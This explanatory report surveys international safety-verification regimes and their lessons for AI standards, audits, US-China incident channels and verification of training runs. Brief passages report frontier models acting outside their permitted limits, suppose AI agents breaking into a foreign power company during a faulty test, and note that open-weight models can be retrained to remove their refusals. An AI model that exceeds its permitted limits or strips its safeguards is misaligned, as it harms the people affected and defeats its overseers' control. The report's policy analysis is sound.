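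The lower limit makes sense for two reasons. Deep evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so it is harder to know whether a foreign laboratory was as strict as a domestic one. They also require access to a company's source code and may draw on attack methods that a government wants to keep secret. A smaller group of European countries, whose certifiers know each other's work well, agreed to recognise higher levels among themselves, especially for smart cards.

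Members periodically check each other's certification bodies, and a government can refuse a certificate on national security grounds. The company still chooses and pays the laboratory, much as in other industries.

Evidence that certified products are safer is thin. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the American scheme lacked good measures of its effectiveness. Even strict evaluations can miss serious flaws. In 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab disclosed a weakness in the cryptographic software on Infineon's security chips that about 80 evaluations at the highest levels had missed over 14 years. An attacker would need physical access to the device and specialised equipment, but the evaluations were supposed to consider such attacks.

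### The conditions that recur

Countries cooperate most readily when an accident in one would hurt the others. A plane crash can kill citizens of a dozen countries and frighten passengers everywhere, and the failure of a large bank can spread abroad within days. No government gains much from having unsafe airlines. But a government that secretly develops weapons may gain power over its neighbours, and a financial centre can profit from the proceeds of crimes whose victims live elsewhere. In such cases, inspectors have to assume that the host may be hiding something, which makes inspections more intrusive and harder to agree on.

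Inspectors also need measurable quantities, such as kilograms of plutonium or capital ratios, so that people from rival countries can reach the same finding. But countries tend to improve what is easiest to document. ICAO's members are better at passing laws than at fixing safety problems, and the FATF found far more compliance on paper than in practice. In Iraq, inspectors counted carefully at the sites they knew about but missed the secret nuclear weapons programme.

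Losing access to a market is often the strongest penalty. ICAO and the FATF mainly publish findings, while the US restricts air routes and banks become wary of payments. This division of labour lets an international body keep its technical role without the power to punish. It also gives countries with large markets most of the influence, and that influence has little effect on a government willing to live without trade, as North Korea has shown. When the US bars new routes until a foreign regulator improves, it uses a containment measure to enforce a standard, and the regulator can get the measure lifted by meeting that standard.

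Each regime learns somewhat less than it could in order to protect secrets. ICAO and the Basel Committee's reviewers examine governments and their rules, so they see relatively little of what happens inside companies. Common Criteria members share certificates but not all the evidence behind them, so they accept only limited assurance from one another. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear sites, but it gained its current access only after decades of negotiation and a serious failure in Iraq.

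## Prospects for international AI standards and audits

A government that requires its AI developers to run costly tests may watch them fall behind rivals in a country with no such requirement. Whether it enforces the tests anyway depends on how much it fears an accident and how much it would lose if the other country pulled ahead.

### When standards enforce themselves

Suppose two states each decide whether to enforce the same safety standard. Enforcing it lowers a state's payoff by 2 units, mostly through delay. If only one state enforces it, the other gains a lead worth 3 units and the enforcing state loses 3. Each state that doesn't enforce the standard also adds to the expected harm from accidents. This harm falls on both states equally, because a runaway AI agent or an engineered virus can cross a border.

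If that accident cost is 2, the payoffs are as follows, with state A's first:

| | B enforces | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | −2, −2 | −7, +1 |
| **A does not** | +1, −7 | −4, −4 |

States A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by not enforcing the standard, whatever B does. It gets 1 instead of −2 if B enforces, and −4 instead of −7 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so neither enforces and each gets −4, although each would get −2 if both enforced.

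With an accident cost of 6, the incentives reverse:

| | B enforces | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | −2, −2 | −11, −3 |
| **A does not** | −3, −11 | −12, −12 |

Each state now does better by enforcing the standard, whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty, an inspector or a threat. In this example, this holds when the accident cost exceeds 5, which is the cost of the standard plus the value of the lead. Below 1, even joint enforcement would leave both states worse off. Between 1 and 5, both would gain from an agreement but would be tempted to break it.

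An agreement in that middle range needs verification and penalties. When the accident cost is 2, cheating on a partner that complies gains a party 3, so the expected penalty must be at least 3 to deter it. That means a penalty of 6 if the partner detects half of all violations, and 30 if it detects a tenth.

The collapse of the agreement can itself be a penalty. If the states face the same choice every year, a state that cheats gains 3 once and then loses 2 every year after, because the other side stops complying too. Cheating therefore leaves a state worse off if it values next year's payoff at more than 60% of this year's. But the penalty works only if the other side detects the cheating, and a lead that let one state dominate the other permanently would remove the threat.

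Governments act on what they believe the values are, since nobody knows the real ones. Events in the summer of 2026 gave both the US and China reason to fear accidents more. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot that acted outside their permitted limits. Other beliefs make governments less willing to accept standards. President Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the US and the world. Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore be more useful than it looks, because a government that comes to believe the danger is large will enforce standards for its own sake.

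### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to add a penalty without sending foreign inspectors into AI companies. They call it jurisdictional certification and model it on the regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Two of the twelve contributors worked at Microsoft. The system would work in four steps:

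1. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) agrees on minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and checks its own developers.
3. The IAIO assesses whether a country has suitable laws and can reliably enforce them, and certifies the country if so.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

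In a stricter version, a country would have to adopt the trade restrictions to be certified. Punishing another state usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Here punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch. If a large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

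Countries could choose their own methods of regulation, but the proposal sketches a system of licences. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained frontier models. A small country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which would make good use of scarce auditors.

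The design also protects secrets fairly well, because a developer's own government does the close inspection. The IAIO would still need to know a lot about frontier AI to write useful standards. For example, to set a sensible limit on computing power, it would need to know how much developers can now achieve with a given amount. Trager and colleagues accept that the IAIO could leak dangerous knowledge, but think many standards would not require that knowledge.

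Import bans on products made with uncertified models would be difficult to enforce. Officials can identify an aircraft by its registration number, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Banning the sale of access to these models would be more practical, since governments could enforce the ban against cloud companies and large customers.

The penalty would also be weakest against the countries that matter most. Europe might cut off a small state that lost its certificate, but it would hesitate to cut itself off from American AI. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could escape the rules by moving its most dangerous project into the defence ministry.

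### Two other designs

Mutual recognition would let countries accept one another's audits without creating a new organisation. An international inspectorate would examine developers directly, as nuclear inspectors examine reactors.

| Design | Who examines the developer | What keeps a state to its promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Its own government, which an international body assesses | Loss of trade | Hard to use against a very large market |
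| Mutual recognition | Auditors its own government approves | Other countries stop accepting its audits | Works only where trust already exists |
| International inspectorate | Inspectors from outside the country | Other governments respond to a bad finding | Exposes secrets and probably needs a treaty |

Mutual recognition would be the easiest to start because it would save developers from repeating the same audit in every market. But it requires comparable audits, and the outside checks in Illinois and Europe cover different things, so neither report could replace the other.

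A government also needs to see how its partner's testing body works. According to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. That would give European officials little basis for accepting its verdicts. They could start by recognising only records of how a test was run, much as members of the Common Criteria agreement limit recognition to the less demanding security evaluations.

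### The network of government institutes

The nearest thing to a common testing programme is a network of government bodies that evaluate AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025 and that Britain took over as coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and do not include China.

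The network has published the results of three joint tests:

| Date | Subject | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | One model on three public benchmarks | US, UK and Singapore |
| Early 2025 | Testing in different languages | Singapore, Japan and UK |
| Mid-2025 | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and cybersecurity | Singapore and UK |

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks of mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that the teams recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers. They also ran the tests on two software platforms. Unless they account for these details, two honest laboratories could get different scores from the same model and suspect each other of bad work.

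The next exercise, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), looked for better ways to test models in different languages. The agent exercise also covered nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour on fraud and leaks, and people then annotated the results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the aim was mainly to find problems with the method, not to score the models. The US did not take part in that exercise.

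*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reports that the automated judges it examined were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that relied on them could therefore certify a model as safe when it was safe only in English.

Adan and colleagues also studied how participants divided the work. In every exercise, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the tests. Adan and colleagues caution that whether either country wanted a larger role can't be determined from the records. Still, a government that has never run a test will struggle to check another government's result. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead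 part of the work.

In July 2026 the network agreed on its first guidance for outside evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, try hard to draw out a model's abilities, and compare automated grades with human ones. It covers tests that software can grade, using questions others have already written. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous. It also gives no advice on interpreting results.

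That list of omissions includes most of the evidence a frontier audit needs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next. For now, the network offers some of the shared measurement that mutual recognition would require, but it doesn't certify models or auditors and has no penalties.

### The United Nations and the summits

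The United Nations has wider membership but even less control over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect companies or give orders to states. The panel could still help by giving governments a common account of accidents and risks, which affects how they see their interests.

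A larger UN role would need American support. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the US rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

The global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have also produced only voluntary agreements. Dozens of countries, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it did not bind them to any standard or audit.

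### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any agreement that covers most frontier AI must include the United States and China. Their governments started discussing an official AI dialogue when Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement.

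The US and China made progress in September. After meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the 20th, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue now existed and that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

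An alert channel is a modest and suitable step. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires no strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation.

Officials in Washington can make the call only if they know what happened. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face attack, so the government could not have warned anyone sooner. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the two sides would use the channel well, and Lim and Kok note that companies have no part in it. Earlier lines of communication have not always worked either. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's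 embassy in Belgrade by mistake. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, suggests including industry representatives and reviewing each incident afterwards, which would deal with part of the problem.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US and China would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel at a November dialogue in Shenzhen. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

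Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much broader, since Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another. He described no way to check compliance. AsiaOne's report has no news of the alert channel or the exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

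Competition continued throughout. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, an accusation China called groundless. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

China's statements on AI safety are more favourable to controls than its critics often suggest. It signed the Bletchley declaration on AI risk in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. During his visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). However, Beijing objects to measures that would stop it catching up with the US. It could probably accept a safety standard that applied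 equally to both countries, but it has good reason to distrust one tied to a permanent limit on its chips.

### Checking a rival's promises

Alerts are voluntary messages, but a promise to test or limit frontier models needs verification. In November 2026, twelve researchers from China, the US and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the two countries could verify such promises. The study draws on past cooperation and begins by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "We develop AI responsibly" could become "We have trained no model with more than 10²⁷ operations without an outside test."

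Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and regard them as complementary. The promise about 10²⁷ operations shows why a government might want all three:

- Inspectors could read the developer's records and interview its staff. This oversight would catch careless violations, but a government that wanted to cheat could prepare false records and coach the staff.
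- The developer could supply mathematical evidence of how it trained the model. Trager and colleagues cite a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in which chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the numbers they are working on. An inspector could later rerun a small part of the training and see whether the fingerprints matched.
- Devices in the data centre could measure what the chips, cables or power supply were doing. They would not depend on the developer's word, but both countries would have to trust the devices.

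Neither government is likely to trust equipment that the other designed, since it might produce false readings or steal secrets. Shih and colleagues therefore also consider how the countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They acknowledge that some methods are much more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need further research, testing and talks with officials and companies. Audits can't yet rule out deliberate deception, even at a company that cooperates.

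### Models that anyone can download

Most forms of verification depend on the developer still controlling its model. A developer loses that control when it publishes the weights, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other leading Chinese developers have often done. Anyone with enough chips can then retrain the model to remove its refusals, and running a model takes far less computing power than building one. If an auditor later finds a dangerous ability, the developer can't withdraw the copies.

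An audit of an open-weight model must therefore be stricter and come before publication. Besides testing the model as released, auditors should retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, give it good tools and assess what a capable criminal could do with it. They should also leave a safety margin, because people will find better ways to use the model after the audit.

Open weights make some checks easier. Anyone can confirm that the published file is the one that passed the audit, which prevents a company from showing auditors one model and selling another. Researchers in any country can also repeat the tests without asking the developer for access, as the institutes did with Llama.

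The licensing rules that Trager and colleagues sketch would require developers to prevent unauthorised copying and some kinds of retraining. No published model could meet that condition, so the rules would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold. China might see this as an attack on its companies' strategy. Still, neither government wants terrorists or small hostile states to obtain a model that helps with pathogens. A rule limited to specific dangerous abilities would have a better chance than a general ban, although it would depend on adequate tests for those abilities.

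### Training that nobody declares

Inspectors can check declared chips quite efficiently by sampling. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden project and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if the chips are in a building the inspectors don't know about, the chance is zero. Iraq hid its secret nuclear programme from inspectors in the same way.

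Knowing where the chips are is the best protection against hidden training. Trager and colleagues suggest registering specialised AI hardware, giving each device a unique number, and requiring data centres to account for every advanced chip they buy from manufacturers. Few factories can make such chips, so new chips would be fairly easy to count. But many chips were sold before any register existed, and China is building its own supply chain.

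The size of a training run also helps. Suppose a hidden site has 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time it needs depends on the threshold:

| Training run | Time with 1,000 such chips |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About a month |
| 10²⁵ operations | Nearly 10 months |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 8 years |

A small site would be useless for a very large training run today because the run would take eight years. If better methods let a developer get the same result with a tenth of the computing power, it would take less than ten months. Newer chips are also faster, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. A hidden site could run a copy of a finished model without doing any large-scale training. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find much of what a register missed.

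### Does steering need less agreement?

Governing AI through standards and audits can begin with very few countries. A country that audits its own developers gets some protection even if no others do. Most of the leading developers are American, so a strict US law would cover much of the frontier on its own. Large markets can also spread their rules without a treaty, because companies often prefer to follow the same rules everywhere. Trager and colleagues note that the EU's privacy law has influenced data protection rules in at least 120 countries, and that ISO, the international standards body, was also founded without a treaty.

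Stopping development requires broader agreement from the start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a halt that would need both the United States and China to take part. If either stayed out and kept building, the other would have given up its lead without preventing the danger.

This advantage of steering shrinks as the stakes rise. Requiring developers to keep records of their tests is a small burden, so a country can adopt that rule alone. But requiring them to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor could make a country lose its lead. In the payoff example, if the value of a lead rose from 3 to 30, a state would enforce the standard on its own only if the accident cost exceeded 32. Each side would then want proof that the other was waiting, as it would with a pause.

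Verifying good conduct may be even harder than verifying a halt. Inspectors can check a limit on computing power largely by counting chips and measuring their use. To check that a developer in a rival country tests its models properly and acts on the results, they would need to see the models, the tests and the company's decisions, which are the secrets governments most want to protect. Jurisdictional certification avoids this problem by leaving inspection to the developer's own government. That is reasonable if the government fears accidents, but useless if it is cheating.

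States should start with measures they would take anyway, such as recording tests, reporting incidents and agreeing on how to measure dangerous abilities. Meanwhile, they could build verification tools together before they need them. An agreement that slowed the leading developers would have to wait until those tools worked, and governments might not have them in time.

Export controls complicate this plan. Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line" on chips. That preserves the American lead but gives China no way to earn better access to chips by accepting inspections. Under Trager and colleagues' design, a certificate could be required to buy chips, which would turn a containment measure into a reward for meeting a standard. But access to American chips may become a weaker incentive. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia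 chips it is allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind.
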